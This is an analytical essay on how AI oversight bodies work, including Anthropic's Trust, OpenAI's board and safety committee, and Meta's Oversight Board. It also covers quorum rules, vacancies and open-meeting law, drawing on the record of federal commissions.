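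Fried and the critics mostly agree that outsiders can override the Trust, but they disagree about whether that is a flaw. Fried's argument is strongest if the trustees would lose a conflict anyway, because a modest influence that lasts is then better than a veto that works once. It is weaker if trustees give way too early, and outsiders cannot easily tell when this happens because the Trust meets in private and no open-meeting law applies to it. Fried himself says that the arrangement has yet to face a real test.

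#### The committee of two

Anthropic's safety and risk committee could be easier to control than the full board, because winning over one of its two members is enough to block any decision. If the board had given the committee power to halt releases, that one member could prevent it from doing so.

The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. According to KSL, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, so she helps with nominations to the board that oversees her. The lead independent director is Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

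### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and the outside directors Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever and the three outside directors, who together made up a majority of the board and the minimum for a quorum, removed Altman. Time counts only three directors among those who fired him, perhaps because Sutskever changed his mind within days.

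No open-meeting law applied, so the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman could plan his removal in private. If a law had treated any gathering of a quorum as a meeting, at most three of them could have discussed it without giving notice. Many open-meeting laws allow closed sessions about personnel, but notice of a closed session might still have warned Altman.

The board had nine members until three left earlier in 2023. With all nine present, the dismissal would have needed five votes instead of four. The fifth director might have stopped it or insisted on better preparation.

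Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees, many of whom held valuable shares, threatened to leave for Microsoft. Venture capitalists and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also pressed the board to reverse its decision. Five days after his dismissal, Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The new board began with three members, including D'Angelo.

The four directors had the votes and the legal authority, and one or two more votes probably would not have kept the staff from leaving. They needed employees and investors to accept their reasons, but they had explained very little in public. By their later account, the chief executive they were judging had also controlled much of what they knew.

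Fried told Gioino that everyone on the board who cared about safety had gone and that the directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted. That is a little too strong, because D'Angelo voted to remove Altman and later joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. But Altman kept his job, and several leading safety researchers left.

### OpenAI since the recapitalisation

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained conditions in return for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The conditions preserve the OpenAI Foundation's power over the company's directors and the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. On safety and security matters, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' returns. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors,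 including the committee's chair, who were not on that board.

These conditions address appointment and removal on paper, but the two boards overlap heavily. To replace the company's directors over a safety dispute, most of the Foundation's directors would have to vote themselves off the company's board. Both boards also get much of the same information from the same managers. According to Gioino, Altman selected the current board. Fried thinks its directors are no more constrained than those of 2023. He does not expect them to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks a structure has to work with future directors who may get along less well.

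The safety committee also overlaps with the company's board. Of the committee's four members after the restructuring, only the chair, Zico Kolter, was not a director of the company. If the other three are still members, they outnumber Kolter and the newcomer, Paul Christiano, when all five attend. With only a quorum present, two company directors could outvote Kolter or Christiano.

That does not make the three members sympathisers of the company in the sense used earlier. They may judge a model strictly, and the attorneys general's condition requires them to ignore profits when they do. But anyone who wants the committee to be independent of the company's board should look at which members sit on both, as well as at the committee's size.

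The main change to the committee in 2026 was Christiano's arrival. He joined a month before the deadline for having two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board, and he would count towards that number if he serves only on the Foundation's board. Fried warned that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. If they agreed, the two officials could weaken the committee's independence without a committee vote.

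### Meta's Oversight Board

With 22 members, Meta's Oversight Board is large enough to hear disputes about posts in panels of five. Each panel sends its draft decision to the whole board for approval. The board does not approve Meta's AI models before release.

Panels let a large board take many cases, but they do not by themselves protect it against members who favour the company it oversees. If Meta had won over nine of the 22 members, roughly the same proportion as two out of five, a randomly chosen panel of five would have a sympathetic majority about 32% of the time. Review by the whole board corrects this, since nine members are not a majority of 22.

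Meta's Oversight Board is more financially independent than most oversight bodies. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the members, so Meta cannot cut the pay of a member who rules against it, although Meta still decides whether to add money when the fund runs low. Meta chose the first co-chairs and picked the other early members with them. The board now selects new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decide a case.

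The board is much weaker on information and authority. In October 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave some prominent users' posts extra review. Meta must follow the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so could break the law, but it can reject the board's wider policy recommendations. In January 2025 Meta changed its rules on hateful content and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Although the board had 22 members, a trust and protected terms, it could only comment on the changes afterwards, when it criticised Meta for announcing them hastily.

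### Whether headcount matters much

These cases support the objection that authority and information matter more than the number of members. Ben & Jerry's independent directors could not stop Unilever, the OpenAI directors who held four of six votes lost within a week, and Meta's much larger Oversight Board can advise on policy but not decide it. Adding two seats to any of these bodies would probably have changed little.

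Size still matters for a body whose decisions are binding, especially one as small as Anthropic's two-member committee. At OpenAI, requiring three votes to clear a model would prevent two members of the Safety and Security Committee from clearing it when only a quorum is present, without enlarging the committee. A seven-seat board with four outside appointees can lose its outside majority when one of them resigns.

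A larger body can also be better at getting information if each member can request it alone. Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law gives every director the right to inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their position, so a director who suspects that managers left something out of a briefing doesn't need to win a vote. If each director independently had a 20% chance of asking to see the original test results, at least one would ask 49% of the time on a board of three and 79% of the time on a board of seven. On a private board, that director could tell the others what they found the same evening.

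Trustees and members of a parent nonprofit's committee are not directors of the company they oversee, so their posts alone don't give them a director's personal right to inspect its records. Kolter can attend meetings of OpenAI's company board, but he would have to rely on his committee's authority to see the underlying files. Keeping the chair off the company's board makes him more independent of it but also denies him a director's right to the records.

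## Continuity: vacancies, terms of office and the loss of a quorum

Members of oversight bodies often leave because they retire, resign, take another job or are removed by whoever appointed them. Continuity is the body's ability to keep acting, and to keep its knowledge, as members leave. Suppose one member's term on a three-member safety body ended last month and the seat is still empty, and another member resigns the day after a worrying test result arrives. The remaining member may have no power to respond, because one person is not a majority of three seats.

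Even if two new members arrive within a week, they won't know what the company promised about its previous model, which of its tests had proved unreliable, or why the old members let that model through. When a commission has no commissioners, its staff can go on inspecting and keep their knowledge, but nobody can vote on what they find. It is harder for outsiders to notice when a body can still act but has lost its knowledge.

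### Fixed and floating quorums

A fixed quorum is based on all the seats the rules provide, including vacant ones, while a floating quorum is based only on the members in office and so shrinks as seats fall vacant. Delaware's default quorum is fixed for a company's full board and floating for a board committee, and a company can change both within limits.

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission has a quorum rule that *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) calls unique. Three of its five commissioners normally make a quorum, but two are enough when only three are serving. If only two are serving, they can still act for six months after the departure that reduced the commission to two.

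| Members in office (of five seats) | Fixed quorum | Floating quorum | Consumer Product Safety Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Cannot act | 2 | 2, for six months |
| 1 | Cannot act | 1 | Cannot act |

On a five-seat body that decides by a majority of those present, a decision at a bare quorum takes two votes under all three rules, as long as at least two members can act. As fewer members can act, a floating quorum therefore reduces the number who must hear the arguments before it reduces the number who must agree. If only one member is left, that person can exercise the whole body's powers alone. Where an open-meeting law applies, a floating quorum also reduces the number of members who may talk privately.

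A fixed quorum guarantees that several people take part in every decision, but it also lets anyone who can empty the seats, or refuse to fill them, shut the body down. Members can do the same by resigning. During the first Trump administration, there were rumours that the only Democrat on the Federal Communications Commission would resign to stop the others repealing its net-neutrality rules. Recusals can also block a decision on a single case. The Federal Trade Commission used to need three of its five members for a quorum, but after its chair had repeatedly stood aside, it changed the requirement to a majority of those in office and not recused. AI oversight bodies could easily have the same problem, since so many experts have worked for the companies or invested in them.

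The Consumer Product Safety Commission needed its unusual quorum rule in May 2025, when President Trump removed three of its five members. An ordinary fixed quorum would have stopped the commission from acting that day, but the rule let the two remaining members continue for six months. This gives time for new appointments, though in this case the president had chosen which two members remained.

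### Quorum losses at federal commissions

English and American judges developed default quorum rules in disputes about town councils, companies and legislatures. Under these common-law rules, a majority of the members is a quorum, a majority of those present decides, and a body may not change its own quorum unless a statute or charter expressly allows it. Legal authorities disagree about whether vacant seats count when calculating the quorum, though company law consistently counts them. Bednar and Phillips note that a fixed quorum does less harm to a company than to a federal commission, because a company's remaining directors can usually fill vacancies themselves, while commissioners must wait for the president to nominate a new member and, in most cases, for the Senate to confirm them.

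Federal courts have not applied the common law consistently. In 1980 an appeals court allowed a majority of the Interstate Commerce Commission's sitting members to act for it. The Supreme Court was stricter with the National Labor Relations Board in 2010. That board has five seats and a quorum of three. When it was about to shrink to two members, it delegated all its powers to a group of three, one of whom was about to leave. After that member left, the other two continued to decide cases. The Court held that they had no authority to do so, and noted that on the government's reading, the delegation would have been valid even if the third member had belonged to the group for only one minute.

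Bednar and Phillips collected the rules of 76 federal commissions. Congress had set a quorum by statute for 41 of them, and 28 of those quorums were fixed. The other 35 had no statutory quorum, so most of them wrote their own rules. Nine chose a floating quorum and six a fixed one, and Bednar and Phillips could find no rule for twelve. They conclude that Congress prefers rules that protect deliberation, while commissions prefer rules that let them keep working.

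Fifteen commissions went without a quorum for at least a month between January and 7 October 2025. The immediate cause was removals by the president at eight, resignations at three and expired terms at three. The fifteenth, an insurance licensing body, had never had enough members to begin operating.

#### A nuclear safety board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which reviews safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites, is probably the closest of the fifteen to an AI safety body. It lost its quorum when a member resigned on 31 January 2025 and still lacked one on 7 October.

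Congress had protected this board better than most. A member whose term has expired may stay on if the board would otherwise lose its quorum. The president must nominate someone within 180 days after a term expires or explain to the Senate why he has not. If the board does lose its quorum, the chair and one other member can use its powers for up to a year. But the right to stay on does not help when a member wants to leave, and nobody can enforce the 180-day deadline.

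The board's officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that after a year without a quorum the technical staff would go on working, but the board could not issue recommendations or hold hearings and could give the department little more than non-binding advice. An AI safety body in that position might have engineers who knew that a model was dangerous but no one with the authority to halt its release.

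#### Who gains when a body cannot act

The Merit Systems Protection Board has three seats and hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. It lost its quorum in March 2025, after one member retired and the president removed another. The government was dismissing thousands of employees at the time. The board also lacked a quorum from 2017 to 2022, and 3,800 cases piled up. During that time, an appeals court refused to let employees go straight to court because it considered the missing quorum a "temporary circumstance".

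The president appointed this board and also ran the government whose dismissals it reviewed, so an idle board was convenient for him. A company that chooses its own overseers has a similar incentive to leave seats empty if releases go ahead unless the overseers vote to halt them. If the company needs their approval for each release, it has a strong reason to keep the seats full. Whether overseers must vote to approve a release or to halt it therefore affects continuity as well as the chance of a wrong decision.

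#### Bodies with one member left

After President Trump removed all but one member of the National Credit Union Administration's board, the agency announced that the remaining member was a quorum. Four of the five members of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission resigned in 2025, and the commission's rules make a sole remaining member a quorum.

Bednar and Phillips object that Congress could have put one person in charge of these agencies and deliberately chose several. They want courts to apply a fixed majority quorum wherever a statute is silent or unclear, and they reject rules that let an agency make regulations without a quorum. They accept that some violations would go unpunished and some regulations would become outdated, but existing regulations would at least stay in place until enough members could deliberate about changing them.

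That argument works better for writing regulations than for responding to a danger. If a lone member of an AI safety body wrongly halts a release, the company loses some time and money, but a dangerous model may reach the public if nobody can halt it. A rule could let a lone member pause a release for 30 days but not approve one. Some commissions already limit their remaining members in this way. A lone member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, for example, can help the parties reach a settlement but not decide their case.

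Bednar and Phillips also argue that a fixed quorum discourages presidents from emptying commissions, because a commission needs a quorum to carry out the president's policies. This gives no protection when a president wants the agency to do nothing. President Trump removed the boards of the African Development Foundation, the Inter-American Foundation and the Institute of Peace as part of a plan to eliminate the three organizations. For such cases, Bednar and Phillips suggest that courts block any removal that would leave a commission without a quorum until the Senate has confirmed a replacement. They made this suggestion expecting the Supreme Court to strike down the laws that protect commissioners from dismissal without cause.

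### How much extra seats help

Suppose each seat on a body has an occupant 80% of the time, independently of the other seats. The chance A that enough members are in office for a fixed majority quorum comes from the same kind of sum as Condorcet's jury theorem, with 0.8 in place of 0.7:

A = the sum of C(n, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(n − k), for every k from q to n

On a three-seat board, all three seats are filled 51.2% of the time and exactly two are filled 38.4% of the time, so the board has enough members for a quorum 89.6% of the time.

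| Seats | Fixed quorum available | Average days a year without one | Exactly one member in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 38 | 9.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 21 | 0.6% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 12 | 0.04% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 7 | Under 0.01% |

Expanding a board from three seats to five nearly halves the time it spends without a quorum, but expanding from seven to nine cuts it by about five days a year, which may not justify finding two more qualified people.

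On a three-seat body, a floating quorum helps only by letting one person act alone, which would happen 9.6% of the time. A five-seat body lacks a fixed quorum 5.8% of the time, and for most of that time (5.1% of the total) it still has two members in office. A floating quorum would let those two act, but only if they agreed, so it is much safer with five seats than with three.

These figures assume that everyone in office attends. If each member also missed one meeting in ten, a three-seat board would have a quorum at 80.9% of its meetings and a five-seat board at 86.2%.

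### Departures that come together

The model's weakest assumption is that seats fall vacant independently. One president dismissed three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission together, and OpenAI's board lost five of its six directors within a week in the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal. If each of six seats were independently empty 20% of the time, at least five would be empty at once only 0.16% of the time.

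To allow for this, suppose a shared cause, such as a mass dismissal, leaves most seats empty 5% of the time, and the earlier model holds otherwise. A quorum is then available 85.1% of the time with three seats, 89.5% with five, 91.8% with seven and 93.1% with nine. Adding more seats cannot raise the figure above 95%.

Protest is probably the most likely reason for several members of an AI company's oversight body to resign at once, and the effect depends on the quorum rule. Suppose OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has five members, and three resign because the company wants to release a model they consider dangerous. With a fixed quorum of three, the remaining two could not approve anything. Under Delaware's default for committees, the quorum would shrink to two, and they could approve the model immediately, even though most of the original committee had opposed it.

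No open-meeting law applies to this committee, so the public might hear about the resignations but not the vote that followed. Under a floating quorum, members who want to protest should usually stay and vote against the release, unless leaving is the only way they can speak publicly.

### The Trust's vacancies since 2023

Anthropic's Trust has had vacancies for most of its existence. Anthropic announced it in September 2023 with five trustees, whom the company's board had chosen after a year-long search: Jason Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who still chairs the Trust; Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee three years later.

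| Date | Change | Trustees in office |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the first trustees | 5 |
| By April 2024 | Matheny and Christiano leave | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

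Between the announcement and early December 2026, the Trust had three trustees about 56% of the time and four about 26%. It had all five at most 18% of the time, and less if Matheny or Christiano left before April 2024. On average, about 70% of its seats were filled, below the 80% in the model.

If each seat on a five-seat body were filled 70% of the time, independently of the others, the body would lack a fixed quorum of three 16% of the time. The Trust has never had fewer than three trustees, so it has always had enough members for one. Its members may have timed their departures to preserve a quorum, since Anthropic (2026) announced Bahl's and Robinson's departures together with Cuéllar's arrival.

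Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The company said the Trust would select a successor under its normal process. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn 2026) reports that Stubbs filled one of two open seats and that the other has been vacant since Cuéllar left. Cuéllar took what he had learned while overseeing the company into its management. A rule barring trustees from joining the company for two years after leaving the Trust would have prevented this, but it might also have deterred him from becoming a trustee.

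Anthropic's 2023 announcement covered the trustees' terms and how they choose successors, but gave no quorum and no deadline for filling a seat. If the Trust's quorum is a majority of its five seats, all three trustees then in office had to take part, and one long illness could have prevented the Trust from electing or removing a director. If the quorum is a majority of the trustees in office, two could have exercised the Trust's power over Anthropic's board without the third. Outsiders need to know which rule applies to judge how serious the vacancies were.

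The Trust was two members short in May 2026, when Jay Kreps left the company's board and the Trust's directors lost their majority there.

Turnover has probably hurt the Trust's knowledge more than its power to act. Nine people have served as trustees and five have left. In early December 2026, Shah had served for more than three years, Fontaine for 18 months, Bernanke for five months and Stubbs for less than two months. If Shah left, no remaining trustee would have been there when the Trust elected its first directors. The Trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware institution that Morley and colleagues describe as having narrow administrative powers. It may keep the records in order, but it is unlikely to replace the judgment of someone who took part in earlier decisions.

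### Remedies and what they cost

Staggered terms keep members' terms from all ending at once. Suppose one term ends each year and whoever makes the appointments refuses to fill any seat. If a quorum is a majority of all seats, including vacant ones, a three-seat body would lose its quorum after two years, a five-seat body after three, a seven-seat body after four and a nine-seat body after five. A nine-seat body could outlast a hostile president's four-year term, but its members would need nine-year terms, and someone appointed for their understanding of today's AI models may be badly out of date long before their term ends.

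Anthropic plans to stagger its board eventually. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the co-founders have left and their special voting share is gone, the directors will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. With seven directors, no more than three terms would normally end in one year, so the other four could still make a quorum under Delaware's default rule. But staggering also protects bad directors. Most large American companies now elect all their directors every year, which makes the directors more responsive to shareholders.

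A holdover rule lets members stay after their terms end until a successor takes office. Bednar and Phillips found one at 58 of their 76 commissions, and at 33 of those a member can stay indefinitely. The rule takes little effort and keeps experienced people in place, but it works only if they are willing to stay. For example, the Merit Systems Protection Board member who retired in 2025 could have served for up to another year. Holdover also weakens independence, because a member whom the appointer can replace at any time has a reason not to displease the appointer. Bednar and Phillips would keep ordinary holdovers short and extend them only when a departure would leave the board without a quorum, as Congress did for the nuclear safety board.

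Only four of the 76 commissions have a deadline for filling vacancies. A deadline needs a consequence, such as letting someone else choose if the appointer misses it. It can also lead to rushed choices. Anthropic's search for the first trustees took a year, so a 180-day limit might have forced its board to settle for people it knew less well.

Substitutes can restore a quorum faster. The Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, lost its quorum on 20 January 2025 and regained it on 28 February through acting appointments. Its statute also provides for a temporary board made up mostly of officials who hold other government posts. But such substitutes are often close to the president. An AI oversight body could instead choose independent alternates in advance and have them read every briefing, though it would have to pay them and trust more people with confidential test results.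 Delaware law already lets a company's board name other directors as alternates for a committee. Naming alternates would be an easy improvement for Anthropic's two-member safety and risk committee.

Letting several people or organisations make the appointments reduces the damage any one of them can do by refusing to appoint anyone. At 14 of the 76 commissions, someone other than the president appoints at least one member, and at eight they appoint a majority. However, an outside appointer can have vacancies of its own, as the Trust did when Kreps left Anthropic's board.

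The Trust's existing trustees choose new ones after consulting Anthropic. They can do this without a presidential nomination or Senate confirmation, so in principle they could fill a seat within weeks. In practice the Trust stayed at three members for about 14 months after Christiano and Matheny had left, and it has not returned to five. Suitable people may be hard to find, or the trustees may have been comfortable with a smaller group. A self-selecting body also needs someone else who can appoint new trustees if all of them leave, and Anthropic's announcement did not name anyone.

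The Trust's one-year terms are harder to defend. They probably help recruit busy people, who can commit to one year more easily than to five, and trustees can serve more than one term, as Shah has. But a trustee can leave just as they start to understand the company, and colleagues who find someone difficult can decline to renew them instead of dismissing them. Five-year terms, with one ending each year, would normally leave four experienced trustees in place at each change. Some trustees would still leave early, so the Trust would also need a published quorum and someone outside it with the power to fill a seat that stays empty too long.

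## What counts as a meeting when two members are a quorum

Two members of the three-member safety body are a quorum. Whether they may phone each other about a worrying test result depends mostly on how the law defines a meeting, and federal and state laws define that term differently. No open-meeting law binds the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI or the trustees of Anthropic's Trust, so they can make the same call without checking whether it counts as a meeting.

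### The federal Sunshine Act

The Government in the Sunshine Act covers any agency headed by two or more members if the president appoints most of them with the Senate's consent. ACUS's online overview, *Government in the Sunshine Act*, counts about 50 such agencies, fewer than the roughly 70 that ACUS reported in 2014. A group of members also counts as an agency if the full body has authorised it to act. Congress could keep a new AI regulator outside the Act by putting a single administrator in charge.

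A conversation is a meeting only if enough members take part to act for the agency, which normally means a quorum. Two members of a five-seat body with a quorum of three are too few. The members must also engage in "deliberations". Earlier drafts of the bill used "gathering" or "simultaneous communication", but the Senate changed the wording to exclude much informal talk. The deliberations must also "determine or result in" the joint conduct or disposition of official business. An earlier draft would have covered talk that merely concerned agency business.

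Deliberations about whether to close a meeting, or to hold one at short notice, do not count as a meeting. Two members of a three-seat body may therefore phone each other to arrange an urgent closed session about a test result, as long as they do not discuss the result itself until the session.

The Act requires seven days' notice of a meeting's time, place and subject, and of whether the public may attend. If a majority of the members decide by recorded vote that the agency's business requires an earlier date, they can meet sooner and announce the meeting as early as practicable. The Act sets no minimum notice in that case, so members could meet on the evening a test result arrives.

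The Act allows an agency to close a meeting on ten grounds. Four would rarely concern an AI safety body: internal personnel rules, reports on the condition of banks, personal privacy, and accusations of crime. Law-enforcement records and the agency's own subpoenas, lawsuits and formal hearings might come up more often. The other four grounds could each cover a worrying test result. The agency can protect classified information, which might include details of how a model helps someone build a weapon, as well as a company's trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It can close a meeting if early disclosure would significantly frustrate a proposed action, such as an order halting a release that the company might otherwise rush out. It can also withhold information that another statute requires it to keep secret.

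No ground for closing a meeting covers members who only want to speak frankly. ACUS lists a 1982 ruling that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not close budget meetings by arguing that openness would frustrate its plans. In 1989 another court, applying the same wording under a related law, refused to let a commission close a meeting to encourage candour. Congress can allow closed deliberations in the statute that creates a body. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had a rule that let it close its deliberations on safety recommendations. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule, accepting the board's view that its own statute allowed the secrecy, according to ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Bd* (1992).

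An agency may close a meeting only if a majority of its entire membership approves the closure in a recorded vote, and absent members cannot vote by proxy. Within a day of the vote, the agency must publish how each member voted, a written explanation and a list of the people it expects to attend. Its chief lawyer must certify that the closure is lawful. The agency must also keep a full transcript or recording for at least two years, though detailed minutes are enough for meetings about bank reports, sensitive financial information or formal hearings.

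To hold even a ten-minute phone call this way, the two members of the safety body would have to vote to meet early, vote to close the session, obtain the lawyer's certificate, announce the meeting and record the call. Either of them could prevent the call by voting no, unless the third member voted yes.

The penalties for breaking the Act are mild. Anyone can sue within 60 days of a meeting, and the agency must then justify its conduct. The court can release the transcript or forbid future violations, but it cannot overturn the members' decision in such a suit. Courts reviewing the decision in other proceedings have more freedom, but ACUS reports that none has ever reversed an agency's action for breaching the Act. If a commission halted a company's model, the company would probably gain little by proving that two commissioners had talked illegally.

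### How the courts narrowed the definition

In October 1979, three of the Federal Communications Commission's seven members attended conferences with European and Canadian regulators. They hoped to persuade the Europeans to accept new American competitors in overseas telecommunications. ITT, one of three American companies already in the market, opposed the new entrants and wanted the sessions held in public. The three members were too few for a quorum of the full commission but enough for one of its Telecommunications Committee, which could approve carriers' applications on the commission's behalf.

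ITT won in the appeals court but lost in the U.S. Supreme Court, which held unanimously in *FCC v. ITT World Communications, Inc* (1984) that the conferences were not meetings. The justices took their definition from a 1978 guide that the office of ACUS's chairman had prepared at Congress's request. Under it, a discussion counts if it is "sufficiently focused on discrete proposals or issues" that the members taking part are likely to form "reasonably firm positions" on matters pending or likely to arise before the agency. At the conferences, the commissioners had only received background information and exchanged views on carrying out decisions the commission had already made. The justices also held that the sessions were not meetings "of an agency", because the commission had not convened them and could not control their procedures.

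The Court added that a committee falls under the Act only when it deliberates on matters within its formally delegated power. Delegation is therefore risky for a public AI commission that values private discussion. Suppose a five-seat commission asks two members to study a test result and report back. They can talk freely, because they are neither a quorum nor a body with delegated power. If the commission instead gives the pair authority to halt a release, the pair becomes a small agency with a quorum of two, and a conversation between them about halting the release becomes a meeting. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, so it would have the same problem if the Act applied to it.

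The five-seat Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been stricter than the Supreme Court required. From 1977 it treated any discussion of its business by three or more commissioners as a meeting, however informal. It adopted the Court's wording in 1985 but, after criticism, kept applying its old rule until 1999. The commissioners then proposed to talk privately about topics such as how well the agency was functioning and what challenges it would face over the next five or ten years. They told Congress that they would keep specific pending matters, such as licences and permission to restart reactors, for meetings under the Act.

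The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, asked the appeals court in Washington to strike down the new rule. It pointed out that the Supreme Court's definition of a meeting as talk that "predetermines" a decision came from a Senate report's passage on three-member agencies. NRDC argued that Congress meant this looser standard only for agencies where two members are a quorum, and that larger agencies could keep only casual remarks private. Garland (2000), in *Nat Resrc Def Cncl, et al v. NRC, et al*, wrote for the court that these arguments "would give us some pause" if the judges were deciding the question afresh. But the court upheld the rule because the Supreme Court had applied its definition without limiting it to small agencies.

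NRDC also wanted the commission to keep records of its private discussions, since otherwise nobody could check whether they had become meetings. The court refused because the Act imposes no duties on a gathering that is not a meeting. The commission had volunteered to log the date, subject and participants of scheduled private discussions for six months. NRDC was probably right that the rule is hard to enforce, because an outsider would have to show that a conversation was likely to firm up the members' views without any record of what they said.

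Under these two cases, members of a federal agency may discuss anything in private, including how they will vote, if fewer than a quorum take part. When a quorum takes part, a private conversation must stay general enough that nobody is likely to settle on a position about a particular decision.

### Three seats and five seats

On a body of five, two members are not a quorum, so they can argue privately about halting a release and agree on a joint position. On a body of three, any conversation between members involves a quorum, so they can safely talk in private only about general matters. Two members could discuss how safety tests work or which experts the staff need, but not whether a particular test result makes a particular model too dangerous to release.

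Congress did consider agencies so small that two members are a quorum. The Senate report that NRDC relied on said the bill was not meant to stop any two members, whatever the agency's size, from holding informal background discussions that clarify issues and bring out different views. Where two members are a quorum, the report said, they should not go so far as to predetermine official actions.

The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), whose board has three seats, found this warning hard to follow. In a 2001 letter reported by CU Times, it objected that a simple exchange of views between two members "could result in a consensus", which could make the conversation a meeting. It added that Congress had known about the problem but "offered little in the way of guidance". Members therefore have to predict how a conversation will end before they start it. Two members who expect to disagree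 about a test result may find that they agree, and by then they may already have held an illegal meeting.

The eCFR's *Public Observation of NCUA Board Meetings Under the Sunshine Act* defines a meeting of the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) board as any deliberations by two or more members. Another of the agency's rules in the eCFR requires two of the three members to agree before the board can take any action. The two members needed to approve an action therefore cannot deliberate about it together without holding a meeting. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of meeting* (1980) sets the same threshold of two for the Federal Labor Relations Authority.

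The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which also has three members, decides disputes over workplace safety citations. A former deputy general counsel of the commission, writing for the Cato Institute, complained that after 1976 commissioners could no longer visit or phone each other about a draft opinion, so staff lawyers went in their place. The former counsel argued that this defeats the purpose of having commissioners, because the president chooses them for their own training and experience, and they, not their staff, must answer for the decisions.

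The central complaint is sound, because a conversation between two commissioners about the wording of an opinion concerns a particular pending decision. But the complaint goes too far in treating every case-related visit, call or email between them as a meeting. Under the Supreme Court's test, a call about the timetable for a case would not be one. The Act also lets an agency use one vote to close a series of meetings on the same matter within 30 days. An agency that mostly holds formal hearings can adopt rules that let it close each meeting by a vote at the start, without a week's notice. The commissioners would still have to record each conversation or keep minutes of it.

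A 2013 study for ACUS recommended that once an agency had properly closed a meeting about a formal case, its members be allowed to discuss that case further without repeating the procedure. Congress has not adopted this narrow change. The Cato article blames press organisations, whose representatives told ACUS that officials should get used to discussing substance in public. An AI safety body would probably have the same trouble, because it too would have to write reasoned decisions about particular companies and revise them as members raised objections.

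Expanding a three-member board to five lets two members confer without forming a quorum. Wilner's *STB* describes a proposal to expand the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, from three members to five for this reason. Deb Miller, one of the three members at the time, wanted to let members meet interested parties privately, but had "no idea" where her two colleagues stood. Wilner still questioned how useful private talks between two members would be if they excluded the other three.

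### What vacancies do to private pairs

Congress expanded the Surface Transportation Board from three seats to five in 2015, but at the start of 2020 only three members were in office. Two of them, Patrick Fuchs and Marty Oberman, attended the same conference in California. They could not discuss pending cases there because two of the three serving members were a quorum. Fuchs told Trains magazine that a full board of five would let the two of them negotiate in private. Oberman called the restriction "idiotic", given the complexity of the board's decisions.

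Under a floating quorum, two members of a five-seat body can still discuss pending decisions privately after one member leaves, but a second departure lowers the quorum to two and no pair can do so. If each seat is filled 80% of the time, as in the earlier model of vacancies, a five-seat body has only two or three members, and so cannot hold these private discussions, 25.6% of the time. For a seven-seat body, the figure is 3.3%.

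Under a fixed quorum of three, two members can always talk privately without holding a meeting. Even if only two of five members remain, they may discuss every pending case in private, because they cannot decide any of them. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, uses an intermediate rule. According to Counsel Stack's *Quorum and voting requirements*, its quorum is three and falls only when fewer than three members are in office. With three members in office, any two can still talk privately. But if one of the three steps aside from a case because of a conflict of interest, the other two become a quorum for that case and can no longer discuss it privately.

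Recent vacancies have made this a practical problem. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission had two of its five seats filled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Litigators Urged to Challenge Potentially Inquorate Agencies* (2026). Because its quorum shrinks as seats become vacant, the two remaining commissioners were a quorum and could not privately discuss how to decide a case. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the NCUA each had one member with no colleague to deliberate with, so there was almost nothing for an open-meeting law to make public.

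### Private discussion with a published summary

Congress has twice given a small body a way around this problem. Under the 2015 law, a majority of the Surface Transportation Board may discuss business in private if they take no vote or other official action, everyone present is a member or employee, and the board's general counsel attends. The board must publish a list of those present and a summary of the discussion within two business days. If the discussion directly concerns an ongoing proceeding, the board publishes them on the day of its final decision instead. Fuchs and Oberman could have talked in California if they had brought the general counsel, but they could not have made a deal there.

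The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Government in the Sunshine Act* (2021) implements a similar exception. It needs no advance notice or transcript, but it also requires a member of each political party represented on the board to be present. This prevents a majority from one party from settling matters alone, so on a three-member body with two members from one party, those two could not use the exception by themselves.

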